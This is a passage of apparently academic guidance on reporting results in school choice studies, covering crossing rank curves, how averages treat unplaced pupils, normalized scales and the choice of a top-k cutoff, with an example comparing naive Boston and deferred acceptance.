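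When two curves cross, a study should report the cutoffs where they cross and the size of the gap on either side. A tiny deficit after a large lead changes the verdict only for points that put a lot of weight on the later cutoffs. Readers can work out how much weight that takes, as in the Mexico City example.

A report that gives an average should say how it treats agents without a place. If the average covers only agents with a place, a mechanism can improve it by leaving the hardest cases out, and a reform that finds places for them can appear to make things worse. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* avoids the second problem by averaging over the pupils who already had a place before the change. A report that gives normalized results should also state the scale, including the points for last place and the number of items, so that readers can convert the results back into ranks.

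A study that reports only one k should justify that choice with something other than the results, such as evidence on how many schools families find acceptable. In Mennle and Seuken's simulated markets with ten schools, the average curves for naive Boston and deferred acceptance cross between the third and fourth choices, so top-three shares would favour naive Boston and top-four shares would favour deferred acceptance.
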